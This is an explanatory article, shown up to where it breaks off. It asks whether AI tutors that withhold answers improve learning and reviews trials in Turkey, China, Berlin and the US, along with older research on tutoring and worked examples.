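# AI tutors that withhold answers: whether they improve learning, and how a tutor could know its guidance is wrong

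## What a withholding tutor does and how its effect is measured

An AI tutor is a program that helps students with schoolwork by exchanging messages with them. Most of the tutors that companies and schools have introduced since 2023 run on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If a student asks a general chatbot to solve an equation, it gives the solution, which makes it an answer-giving chatbot. A withholding tutor may run on the same model, but its designers have set it up to give hints, questions or partial steps instead of the full answer.

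Withholding tutors are designed around a worry that students who receive answers may finish their exercises and learn little from them. Sal Khan overstated this worry in *Harnessing GPT-4 so that all students benefit*, which announced the education nonprofit Khan Academy's withholding tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023: "Nobody learns anything by being given the answer." Students who explain each line of a worked solution thoroughly do learn well from it, according to VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, a review of research on tutoring. But many students don't do that, and many now have access to a chatbot. In a nationally representative 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, cited in Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, 54% of middle and high school students reported using AI for school.

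### One equation, two tutors

Suppose a student types the equation 2 + 3x = 20 into a chatbot that gives answers. The chatbot replies that subtracting 2 from both sides gives 3x = 18, and dividing by 3 gives x = 6. The student writes down 6 and goes on to the next problem. The exchange doesn't show whether the student read and understood the steps.

A withholding tutor requires the student to start the problem. Suppose the problem is 2 + 3x = 20 and the student writes 5x = 20, a common error that comes from adding the 2 and the 3 even though only the 3 multiplies x. *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn's guide to how tutoring software works, uses this mistake to illustrate a sequence of six hints. In an exchange based on that sequence, the tutor might first point to the sum of 2 and 3 and ask whether adding them is appropriate. The student sees no reason not to, since both are numbers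 on the left-hand side. The tutor then says that the step treats 2 + 3x as (2 + 3)x and asks whether the two are equal. The student isn't sure, so the tutor explains that multiplication comes before addition, which means the 3 stays with the x, and asks what would remove the 2. The student tries 3x = 18, and then gets x = 6 without help.

If the student had stayed stuck, the last hint in VanLehn's sequence would have been an instruction to enter 3x = 20 − 2, which gives the step away. A list of hints ordered from least to most revealing is called a hint ladder. Withholding is a matter of degree, since some designers keep the last hint and others remove it. Researchers call the problem of how much to reveal, and when, the assistance dilemma.

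The student with the withholding tutor has spent several minutes on an equation that the other student finished in seconds. The extra time was worthwhile only if the first student does better than the other next week, working alone on another equation of the same kind.

The hints may also be wrong. Suppose the student had misread the equation as 2x + 3x = 20. Then 5x = 20 is correct algebra, and the tutor has used three messages to correct a mistake the student never made. This is misdiagnosis, a wrong judgement of what the student did or why. The student may notice it, or may come away believing that 2x and 3x must not be added. A worse tutor might accept 5x = 20 and guide the student on to x = 4. That answer is easy to check, because putting 4 back into the original equation makes the left side 14 instead of 20. Wrong hints are harder to catch, because the answer key gives only the final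 answer, 6, and a question like "is that appropriate?" contains no claim that a student could look up. This leaves the question of how the tutor, the student or the school would find out that the guidance was wrong.

### Measuring what students learned

The student who copied the 6 has a perfect score on that exercise. Practice performance, meaning how well students do while the AI is available, is easy to record and to mistake for learning. A company's report that students completed more exercises correctly is therefore not evidence that they learned more. Measuring learning requires an unaided test, which students take without the AI. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed 20 studies with strong causal designs and found that AI tools raised performance on maths practice, programming projects and writing while students had access to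 them. When students later worked without the tools, the effects were mixed.

Even a good unaided test is weak evidence about a tutor if the students who used it differed from the rest to begin with. Keen students or struggling students may sign up first, and that will affect the scores. Random assignment solves this by letting chance decide who gets the tutor, so the groups are alike on average in everything else. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, used this method with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, in March 2026. As each student logged in to a maths practice platform called NUMI, the software randomly assigned the student either to a version with a withholding tutor or to the same platform without AI. It separately chose at random which of two topics the student would practise. A week later the students took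 a short test on both topics. A gain only on the practised topic points to the tutoring, while a gain on both would suggest that the groups differed from the start.

Strong causal evidence on AI in schools is still scarce. Stanford researchers collected 868 relevant papers for October 2025 to June 2026, and Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) judged that 32 of them offered such evidence. Most of those 32 studies took place in colleges and universities. The 20 earlier studies bring the total to 52, of which 42 concern tools that students use.

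Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers convert results to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around their average. The effect of a tutor in SD is

(average score with the tutor − average score in the comparison group) ÷ SD of the scores.

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1 SD lifts an average student from the 50th percentile to the 84th, and an effect of a third of an SD lifts the same student to about the 63rd. For a feel of the size in actual questions, take Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, who tested students on 27 questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. There 0.25 SD came to 4.09 percentage points, or roughly one question. (Their SD is the spread of students' gains between two tests, which need not equal the spread of the scores themselves. Small differences of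 this kind are one reason to be wary of ranking trials by their second decimal.)

Some students who receive a tutor will never open it. Suppose a school assigns a tutor to 100 students and 40 use it. Those 40 gain 0.25 SD on the unaided test and the other 60 gain nothing, so the average gain is 0.10 SD. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being assigned the tutor whether or not a student uses it. Comparing only the 40 users with students who had no tutor would bring back the selection bias that random assignment removed, because those 40 chose to use it. The 0.10 is also the more relevant figure for a school deciding whether to buy the tutor, since it would be buying for the other 60 too. But the figure depends on both how well the tutor teaches and whether students are willing to use it, so a low result alone doesn't show which was the problem.

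The choice of comparison group probably causes more confusion than any other part of the measurement. In the summer of 2026, Northcutt and colleagues, at the company Handshake AI, gave students, mostly aged 18 to 23, an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, an hour with a human tutor on a video call, or an hour of educational videos unrelated to the exam. The AI tutors were general models with light prompting, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 Pro, and were not set up specifically to withhold answers. On the unaided test straight afterwards, the AI groups had gained 6.15 percentage points more than the students who watched videos, which shows that an hour of tutoring beats an hour of something irrelevant, as few people doubted. They had gained 0.58 points less than the students with human tutors, a gap too small to distinguish from zero, which puts the AI tutors roughly level with paid professionals.

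Comparing an AI tutor with a textbook is a stricter test than comparing it with unrelated videos. Walker and colleagues describe a 2026 trial by Heldreth and colleagues in which 58 American high school students studied neuroscience with either a static digital textbook or an AI platform. The platform group scored higher, both immediately and several days later. But the platform also added quizzes, feedback and review prompts, which the trial did not test separately, so how much of the gain came from the AI is unknown. Oreopoulos and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same software with and without AI.

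None of these comparisons isolates the effect of withholding answers. To do that, the comparison students also need an AI, ideally the same model, set up to give answers. If the students with the withholding tutor then do better, the tutor may have helped them learn, or the answer-giving chatbot may have hindered the other group. Adding a third group with no AI would let researchers distinguish these explanations.

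### From Bloom to language models

Hopes for AI tutors go back to 1984, when the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by 2 standard deviations over ordinary class teaching, enough to take an average student to the 98th percentile. In *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), Paul von Hippel of the University of Texas found that the evidence came almost entirely from the dissertations of two of Bloom's students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They had randomly assigned children in the 4th, 5th and 8th grades to three weeks of class teaching, class teaching with extra quizzes and feedback, or tutoring.

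The tutored children did score 2 SD higher than those in ordinary classes, but they had also taken the extra quizzes, with corrections and retests, and received about an hour more instruction a week. Children who got the quizzes and feedback but no tutor scored 1.1 SD above ordinary classes, which leaves about 0.9 SD for everything else the tutors did. The test was also narrow, covering three weeks of probability or map-making, which the experimenters chose because the children had never studied them. According to the Education Next article, a 1982 review found that tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on tests the researchers wrote themselves, but by only 0.27 SD on standardised ones. A 2020 review of 96 randomised studies found an average gain of 0.37 SD, and none of the studies reached Bloom's figure. About a third of an SD on a broad test is a fairer benchmark for an AI tutor than 2 SD.

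Software had been tutoring students for decades when Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist, reviewed the experiments in 2011. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) tabulated the averages. Answer-based software gives hints and feedback on the final answer only, while step-based software responds to each line of the student's work.

| Comparison | Number of effects | Average effect (SD) |
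|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software against no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 |
| Step-based software against no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 |
| Human tutor against no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 |
| Step-based software against answer-based software | 2 | 0.40 |
| Human tutor against step-based software | 10 | 0.21 |

Step-based programs, which follow students' work line by line, seemed to deliver a surprisingly large share of the benefit of a human tutor. The figure for human tutors rests on ten comparisons. In direct comparisons with step-based software, humans did modestly better, and the difference was statistically reliable in three cases out of ten. A later review, *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), found a median gain of 0.66 SD over conventional teaching across 50 evaluations. As with Bloom's result, the size of the gain depended heavily on whether the test was local or standardised.

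Those programs worked from pre-written hints. Ranganathan, VanLehn and Van de Sande explain that a tutoring system differs from other practice software because it contains some knowledge of the correct solution and bases its help on it. For the slip from 2 + 3x = 20 to 5x = 20, an author had to notice that students make this error, work out the cause, and write a text template with gaps for the numbers. The program filled the gaps when a student entered a matching step. Each program applied a fixed policy to steps that no author had foreseen. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, a program for high schools, marked them wrong, while SQL-Tutor, which taught database queries, accepted them as correct. Either policy will sometimes misjudge a student, but it does so predictably, and a teacher can read every template before a class sees it.

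Experts had to solve each task in advance, which limited the tasks the software could help with. VanLehn illustrates this with two essay questions. An expert can list the points that a good essay on "Why is the sky blue?" must contain, but nobody can anticipate the argument of an essay on "Why are the blues popular?", so the software could help only with the mechanics of writing.

Language models removed that limit. According to Khan Academy's *Top AI-in-Education Moments of 2023*, the Khanmigo pilot opened on 14 March 2023, using GPT-4, which OpenAI was releasing at the time. In a tutor of this kind, the model generates each hint on the spot in response to the student's own words. It can discuss an essay on the blues, or respond to a student who mentions having read the equation as 2x + 3x. But nobody reads the hint before the student does, the same error may produce a different hint the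 next day, and the hint isn't based on a worked solution unless the designers supply one.

Khan conceded at the launch that GPT-4 still made errors in maths. Models have since become far better at maths, but being able to solve an equation doesn't mean a model can work out why a student got it wrong. Students also still object to some of the models' answers. In the 2026 trial by Northcutt and colleagues, the AI tutors wrote their own practice problems and answer keys, and students could press a button to disagree with an answer. Students disagreed most often with GPT-5.4 mini, on about 11% of the quantitative problems they answered. That figure includes every objection, whether or not the student was right.

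## What students learn when the AI supplies the answers

Researchers have tested Khan's claim that nobody learns anything from receiving the answer. They had some students practise with a chatbot that gives answers and others practise without AI, then tested both groups without help. In several studies since 2023, the students who used the chatbot did worse on the test. In others they did better, which is hard to reconcile with Khan's claim.

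### A Turkish high school in 2023

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported the best-known of these experiments, with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the paper in 2025. In the autumn term of 2023, about fifty classes in the 9th, 10th and 11th grades each had four 90-minute maths sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, and the students practised on a set of problems and then took a closed-book exam. Every exam question closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

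The classes differed only in what students could use while they practised. The school fills its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three groups. Students in the control group had their textbook and notes. Students in the second group also had a laptop with "GPT Base", which was GPT-4 in a chat window much like ChatGPT's. The third group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model and chat window but gave the model much longer instructions.

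Bastani and colleagues' working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints the instructions given to GPT Base and GPT Tutor for one problem, finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base received the problem and was told to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the answer usually got one. For GPT Tutor, the school's teachers also supplied the correct solution, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, the steps leading to it, and the mistakes students were likely to make, with a response to each. If a student said that the slope of the original line was 2, for example, GPT Tutor was to warn that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope. It was also told to ask for the student's work before helping, to start with as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution.

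GPT Tutor was therefore a withholding tutor and GPT Base an answer-giving chatbot, and a third group had no AI at all. These are the scores out of 100, adjusted for students' earlier grades:

| What students had during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| The same, plus GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| The same, plus GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

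GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% below the control group, a loss of 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 SD. The percentage makes the loss look larger than it is because the control group's average was so low.

The GPT Tutor students scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice but no better on the exam, so the safeguards removed the harm without adding a clear benefit. The margin of error allows for a small gain, but one larger than about 0.08 SD is unlikely.

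The control students also practised, so the GPT Base students' lower exam scores show only that practising with answers on request taught less than practising with a textbook. The GPT Base students may still have learned something from their practice. To find out, the researchers would have needed some classes that did no practice.

GPT-4 was often wrong, which could also explain the loss. Bastani and colleagues sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time. Its reasoning was faulty in 42% of replies, and its arithmetic in 8%. GPT Tutor rarely made such errors because the teachers had given it the solutions. So the two tutors differed in accuracy as well as in what they withheld, and GPT Base might have caused the loss by teaching bad methods.

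The researchers found no evidence that exam scores dropped most on questions whose practice versions GPT-4 usually reasoned through wrongly, as they should have if its bad methods had misled students. GPT-4's arithmetic slips also hurt practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although a high-school student reading the solution should catch arithmetic slips more easily. Both results suggest that students were copying, and the chat logs fit this. Students with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer, while students with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem and increasingly offered their own attempts over the four sessions. This evidence is indirect, however, and giving both chatbots the solutions would have been a cleaner test.

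The students misjudged how the tutors had affected them. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had done worse on the exam or learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done significantly better. Even high-achieving students were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work. If a school asks its students whether an AI tutor is helping them, their answers may therefore be wrong.

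### When the answers are correct

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of GPT-4's errors by putting each problem and its solution in the AI's instructions. They recruited 1,222 adults online, most of them for two experiments on fractions. People in the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get a correct answer just by typing "answer?" After 11 or 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. They could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

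In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%. But some of this gap probably came from how the researchers chose whom to count. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a person who couldn't do fractions could meet that requirement with GPT-5 but not without it. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which made the remaining control group stronger.

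Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared and using that test to decide whom to drop. Among the 585 people left, the gap was smaller. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the other group, a difference of 0.19 SD. It skipped 10%, compared with 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third experiment, with 201 people and reading-comprehension questions, showed the same general pattern. The second experiment is the more trustworthy of the two on fractions, and its evidence for a modest loss in performance is stronger than its evidence for the loss of persistence in the paper's title.

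The loss of 0.19 SD is close to the 0.2 SD loss in Turkey, and here the AI had the right answers. That makes it less likely that GPT-4's mistakes caused the Turkish result. It also means that more accurate models won't solve the problem, since students have more reason to copy from a chatbot that is always correct.

### Students left to themselves

In these experiments, researchers provided the AI, and sessions lasted from a few minutes to an hour and a half. Students doing homework choose their own chatbots and decide how to use them, often for years. Two studies from 2026 tried to measure what happens under those conditions, but neither could use random assignment.

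*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, a platform on which students practise maths and take placement tests. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS. The records don't show whether a student was using a chatbot, so the researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot within seconds, with problems that require moving points on a graph inside ALEKS, which are much harder to give to a chatbot. If students were using AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

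Over the next eleven quarters, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% in college, 31% in high school, and 9% in middle school. The researchers detected no change among fifth graders, who have the least freedom to use a chatbot. In the college placement tests, students sped up on word problems when they were unsupervised, but not when a supervisor was in the room. If clearer problems or quicker students had caused the change, it would have appeared in the supervised tests too.

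In the supervised placement tests, the software also adds about one question in thirty without regard to how the student is doing. Rismanchian and colleagues used these questions to measure what students had retained. Over the same eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a student who used to get 70% right would now get about 64%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were pasting the questions into an AI. The evidence on retention is weaker than the evidence on time. It comes from 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anything from 2% to 44%.

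*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) found a much larger loss in China. The study followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county over 30 months. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked students when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, and about 80% had started by the survey, mostly with general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. The bureau also supplied the students' monthly closed-book exam and homework scores, and the time each assignment took.

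Students who take up AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers compared changes in scores instead of the scores themselves. The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in scores of students who started using AI) − (change in scores of students who never did, over the same months).

Suppose a student starts using AI in March and their score falls from 100 to 82 by September, while the average score of students who never use it rises from 100 to 101. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −18 − 1 = −19. Higher starting scores among the adopters wouldn't affect this estimate. The method assumes that both groups' scores would have moved in parallel if nobody had taken up AI. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups' average scores were almost identical in the ten months before adoption.

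Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were higher by 18% of the baseline mean (the average score of students not yet using AI), and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. But their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20% of the baseline mean, or 1.4 standard deviations.

A loss of 1.4 SD is nearly four times the average gain from human tutoring in the 96 randomised studies that Education Next described. It looks this large partly because the monthly score averages seven to nine subjects, and averages vary less from student to student than single subjects do, which makes the SD smaller. In maths alone the loss was 22% of the mean, or 0.84 SD. Strömberg and colleagues note that their 20% loss is similar to the 17% loss in Turkey, but in SD the Chinese loss in maths was about four times the Turkish one.

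Among all students in the study who had started using AI, scores fell by an average of about 7% on both the high school and college entrance exams. The study's most widely repeated figures, falls of 24% for high school and 18% for college, apply only to students who had started at least two years earlier, and few students in the county had done so. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, presented these larger figures as the overall fall in students' performance.

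The estimated fall of 20% depends on starting dates that students reported themselves, although their teachers had told them to look up when they registered their accounts. A more serious worry is that a student might lose interest in school and start using AI at the same time, so that a fall caused by the lost interest is wrongly attributed to AI. The researchers answer that falls this large were very rare without AI. Few students used AI in 2022 and 2023, so most of those losing interest then would have been non-users, yet only five students in the whole sample had such a fall while not using it. This is a good answer, but the size of the fall is still puzzling because the time saved on homework was only 5 or 6% of students' weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students were also using AI to do other schoolwork, and that an hour of practice teaches more than an hour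 of most other study. Both explanations are plausible, but the data don't show either. The direction of the effect seems well established, but its size needs to be checked in a second study that logs AI use instead of asking students about it.

Losses were larger among heavier users. Students who reported using AI for an hour a week or less lost 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. The strongest third of students lost 24%, and the weakest third lost 16%. After more than five months of use, 81% of users finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost all non-users. These students had high homework scores and very low exam scores. The remaining users took between 50 and 65 minutes, and on exams they did about as well as non-users who spent the same time on homework. They still seemed to be using AI for the work, since their homework scores were higher than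 the non-users'.

The loss has also been shrinking. Five months after starting to use AI, students lost about 25% in early 2023 and about 16% by June 2025. The same decline appears within one group of early users, so it doesn't come from a change in who was using AI. Students or teachers may be learning to cope with AI.

### Two experiments in which a chatbot helped

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment run in a Berlin laboratory in February 2025. The 334 university students spent 25 minutes studying a few pages of an introductory economics textbook, then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text. They were randomly assigned to study with the text alone, with a chatbot available throughout, or with a chatbot that appeared after ten minutes of reading. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and looked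 up relevant passages in the course material before replying, and students could ask it anything.

Students with a chatbot scored 0.23 SD higher on the unaided test than students with only the text. The gain was 0.34 SD for those with access throughout. For those who had to wait, it was 0.13 SD, which could be chance. The researchers had predicted that students who waited would gain more, because they thought ten minutes of reading alone would stop students from relying on the AI too soon. Their abstract calls the 0.21 SD gap between the two chatbot groups significant, but its p-value was 0.066, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The trial doesn't support making students wait, and it provides only weak evidence that waiting hurts. Students who had waited sent a burst of long messages as soon as the chat window opened, whereas those with full access increased their use gradually.

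Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, without tutoring instructions. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Some students, chosen at random, could use any AI they liked, and others could use none. On a short unaided test immediately afterwards, students without AI got 56.3% right, and those with access scored 6.7 points higher (0.27 SD). A week later, when nobody had AI, they were still 5.1 points ahead.

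These are intention-to-treat effects, and only 68% of the students allowed to use AI did, so the gain among actual users was probably larger. Students with access broke the rules more often on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

Students with access to AI spent about as long on the task as those without it, but they spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. They also reported enjoying it more. Their essays were hardly better than the other students' while they had the AI. A week later, when everyone wrote a second essay unaided, the students who had used AI wrote essays that were clearer and more relevant to the question.

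These two trials contradict Khan's claim. Both chatbots answered whatever students asked, and in both trials students who had a chatbot learned more than students who didn't.

### What separates harm from help

The table puts the results into SD. In every row the comparison group had no AI.

| Study | AI and students | Effect on unaided test (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Strömberg and colleagues, maths only | General chatbots; Chinese secondary students, 6 to 10 months after starting | −0.84 |
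| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | GPT-4; Turkish high-school students, 2023 | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | GPT-5 with solutions; American adults | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | GPT-4 with solutions, withholding them; Turkish high-school students, 2023 | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Fischer and colleagues, delayed access | GPT-4-based; university students in Berlin, 2025 | +0.13 (could be chance) |
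| Contractor and Reyes | GPT-4o; American undergraduates | +0.27 |
| Fischer and colleagues, full access | GPT-4-based; university students in Berlin, 2025 | +0.34 |

The tasks were quite different. The students in Berlin were reading about economics to answer questions about it, so if the chatbot explained a term, it gave them what they were supposed to learn. The Turkish students were practising a skill. Their exam tested whether they could find the equation for a new problem, so an equation the chatbot supplied, such as 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, was of no use to them once that problem was over.

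This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest Chinese losses, averaging 27%, were in the social sciences, and politics and geography contain plenty of facts that a chatbot could explain. The Chinese students also had homework to hand in, which a chatbot could produce for them. The rewards differed too. In Turkey, practice scores counted towards grades, so students benefited immediately from copying a correct answer. Liu and colleagues paid a flat fee whether or not the answers were right, which made copying the quickest way to earn it. Fischer and colleagues paid €0.25 for each correct test answer and nothing for anything produced while studying.

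Time may matter as much as money. The students in Berlin couldn't end the study period early, and those in the essay experiment had to stay for at least the first 50 minutes, so AI couldn't get either group out sooner. The Chinese students saved about 19 minutes on every assignment. Outside a laboratory, students usually have something else to do with the time, and even a tutor meant to teach can displace study. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) discusses a randomised trial at an American university in which access to a course's AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD.

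The studies also differ in length, which limits the comparison. The Chinese losses took about six months to reach their full size on monthly exams and two years on entrance exams. Neither study that found gains followed students for longer than about a week. Students who start by asking for explanations may shift to asking for answers once the novelty wears off and they face deadlines, and a one-hour experiment could not detect that change.

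Results also varied with what students asked the AI to do. In the essay experiment, 57% of the students with access had the AI explain concepts and 31% had it draft text. Those who used it mainly as a tutor kept their gains on the knowledge test a week later. Those who mainly had it do the writing produced somewhat better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they no longer had the AI. In the second fractions experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had mostly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

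People chose for themselves whether to ask for hints or answers, so the results don't show that asking for hints protected them. The remaining 12% of that AI group, 37 people, never used the AI and solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% in the control group. Both had worked without AI throughout, so the AI can't have caused that gap. People who choose not to use an AI that would give them the answers are probably more motivated or better at fractions than average, even though the groups' scores on the easy pretest hadn't differed reliably. The same kind of difference could account for most of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

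Only randomly assigning the kind of help avoids this problem, and among these studies only the Turkish one did that. On the exam, students who had used GPT Tutor scored 5 points out of 100 (0.18 SD) higher than students who had used GPT Base. The solutions included in GPT Tutor's instructions may explain part of this difference.

That comparison favours withholding answers, but withholding looks less effective when compared with using no AI. The Turkish students with the withholding tutor did about as well on the exam as those with a textbook. People who asked GPT-5 for hints did about as well as people with no AI, and so did the Chinese students who used AI without cutting their homework time. When students were practising problems, careful use of AI seems to have neither harmed nor improved their learning.

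## Why holding back help can teach more, and when it teaches less

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied how much help to give learners, using human tutors and software with pre-written hints. Their work gives good reasons to expect withholding help to teach more in some cases and less in others. Much depends on whether the student can produce the missing step, which a tutor usually has to guess.

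### Producing a step oneself

A student who reads that 2 + 3x = 20 becomes 3x = 18 only has to agree, but on a test the same student has to decide what to do with the 2. The main argument for withholding is that students should practise producing the step themselves, because the test will require it. Withholding may also prompt students to explain to themselves why a step follows. This self-explanation exposes gaps that reading can leave hidden, and physics students who do more of it tend to learn more.

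In *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003) studied which moments in tutoring led to learning. Two experienced tutors helped 42 University of Pittsburgh students through five physics problems in one-on-one sessions of three or four hours. Tests before and after included questions that each isolated a single principle, such as the rule that a taut string pulls on the objects at its ends. The researchers could then identify which principles a student had learned and check the recording to see what had happened when each one came up.

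However the tutor explained a principle, students rarely learned it unless they had reached an impasse, meaning that they got stuck, noticed an error they had made, or took the right step while doubting it. Once a student was stuck, an explanation sometimes worked, probably because a stuck student knows roughly what is missing and has a reason to listen for it.

The researchers did not assign the impasses at random, though, and similar correlations had already misled in their first analysis, of eight students. There, learning was correlated with taking the step unaided and with shorter discussions, but both correlations disappeared once they allowed for how easy each principle was to learn. The result on impasses comes from a later analysis of five selected principles, and it could still partly reflect differences between students. VanLehn and colleagues also cite a 2001 experiment in which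 students learned equally well whether the tutor or the student did most of the explaining, which is evidence against the view that the student must always do the talking.

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, had students attempt problems before anyone had taught them the method. In one experiment, students who had not yet learned about standard deviation had to decide which of several footballers scored most consistently. Most invented measures that only partly worked, and the teacher then compared these with the standard method. Students who learned in this order generally calculated as well as students who had the lesson first, and they understood the idea better. Kapur called this productive failure. Students seem to learn from their failed attempts what a good method has to deal with, so they get more out of the lesson. Productive failure always includes that lesson, so it supports delaying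 the answer but not withholding it permanently.

### The case for showing the solution

A worked example is a problem printed with its full solution. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reproduces one about a box holding 3 red balls and 2 white ones. Someone draws two balls without putting the first one back, and the problem is to find the probability of drawing red and then white. In the solution, the probability of red on the first draw is 3/5. That leaves 4 balls, 2 of them white, so the probability of then drawing white is 2/4, and the answer is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10. The student reads this and then tries a similar problem.

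In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared algebra students who solved one equation after another with students who alternated between studying a solved equation and solving a similar one. The students who studied examples generally learned more. According to Atkinson and colleagues, laboratory studies showed that students given only practice problems tended to fall back on trial and error, while those who saw examples first often used more efficient methods and paid more attention to how the problems were structured.

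Sweller's explanation is that working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about, has room for only a few items. A beginner solving an equation has to keep track of the goal, the current line and several possible moves. That leaves little room for noticing the pattern that would help with the next equation. A worked example removes the need to search for the right move. In 2006, Sweller, Paul Kirschner and Richard Clark argued that the same problem affects any teaching that leaves beginners to find things out with minimal guidance. Defenders of inquiry teaching replied that good inquiry lessons include a lot of guidance.

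A tutor that withholds answers falls between worked examples and unaided practice, since it makes the student search for a solution but narrows the search with each hint. The classic experiments compared worked examples with practice that came with little or no help, so they probably overstate the case against a tutor that gives good hints. They are more relevant to a tutor that gives vague ones, because a question like "What could you try next?" leaves a beginner with almost the whole search still to do.

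Showing students the solution can also fail to help. Atkinson and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment on circle geometry that used worked examples with the explanation printed separately from the diagram. Students who studied these examples did no better than students who only practised, and they were slower on the test. When the researchers moved the explanations into the diagram, the examples helped again. Students may have the same difficulty matching words to lines when a chatbot explains a diagram in a paragraph of text.

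The advantage of examples also shrinks as students gain skill, and it can reverse, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. A student who already knows the method gains little from reading it again and needs practice to become quick and accurate. The effect suggests that tutors should show more to beginners and hold back more from students who are nearly competent. Some designers have built this into software. For example, the tutor in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) allows more revealing help when a student's mastery is low.

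The reversal doesn't always appear. In *Exploring the assistance dilemma*, McLaren, van Gog and colleagues (2014) compared four kinds of material that gave different amounts of help, including worked examples and examples with mistakes for students to find and fix. Worked examples took the least time and mental effort, but the researchers found no sign that students with low and high prior knowledge benefited most from different kinds of material. Showing beginners how to solve problems and questioning more advanced students is a sensible starting point for a tutor, but it isn't reliable enough to be a rule.

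### When a hint beats an answer

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on tutoring software for schools, coined the term "assistance dilemma" for the question of how to balance giving help against withholding it. They considered it an open problem.

Some numbers make the dilemma easier to see. All of them are invented. Suppose a student who succeeds after a hint gains 1.0 units of learning, and a student who fails after a hint gains 0.1. A student who simply receives the step gains 0.5. If p is the chance that the student succeeds after the hint, then

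expected gain from hinting = 1.0 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.9p.

This is more than 0.5 only when p is above 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%. With other numbers the threshold moves, but there will be one whenever receiving the step teaches more than failing and less than succeeding. It equals

(gain from receiving the step − gain from failing) ÷ (gain from succeeding − gain from failing).

Now take two students, one with a 70% chance of using the hint successfully and the other with a 20% chance.

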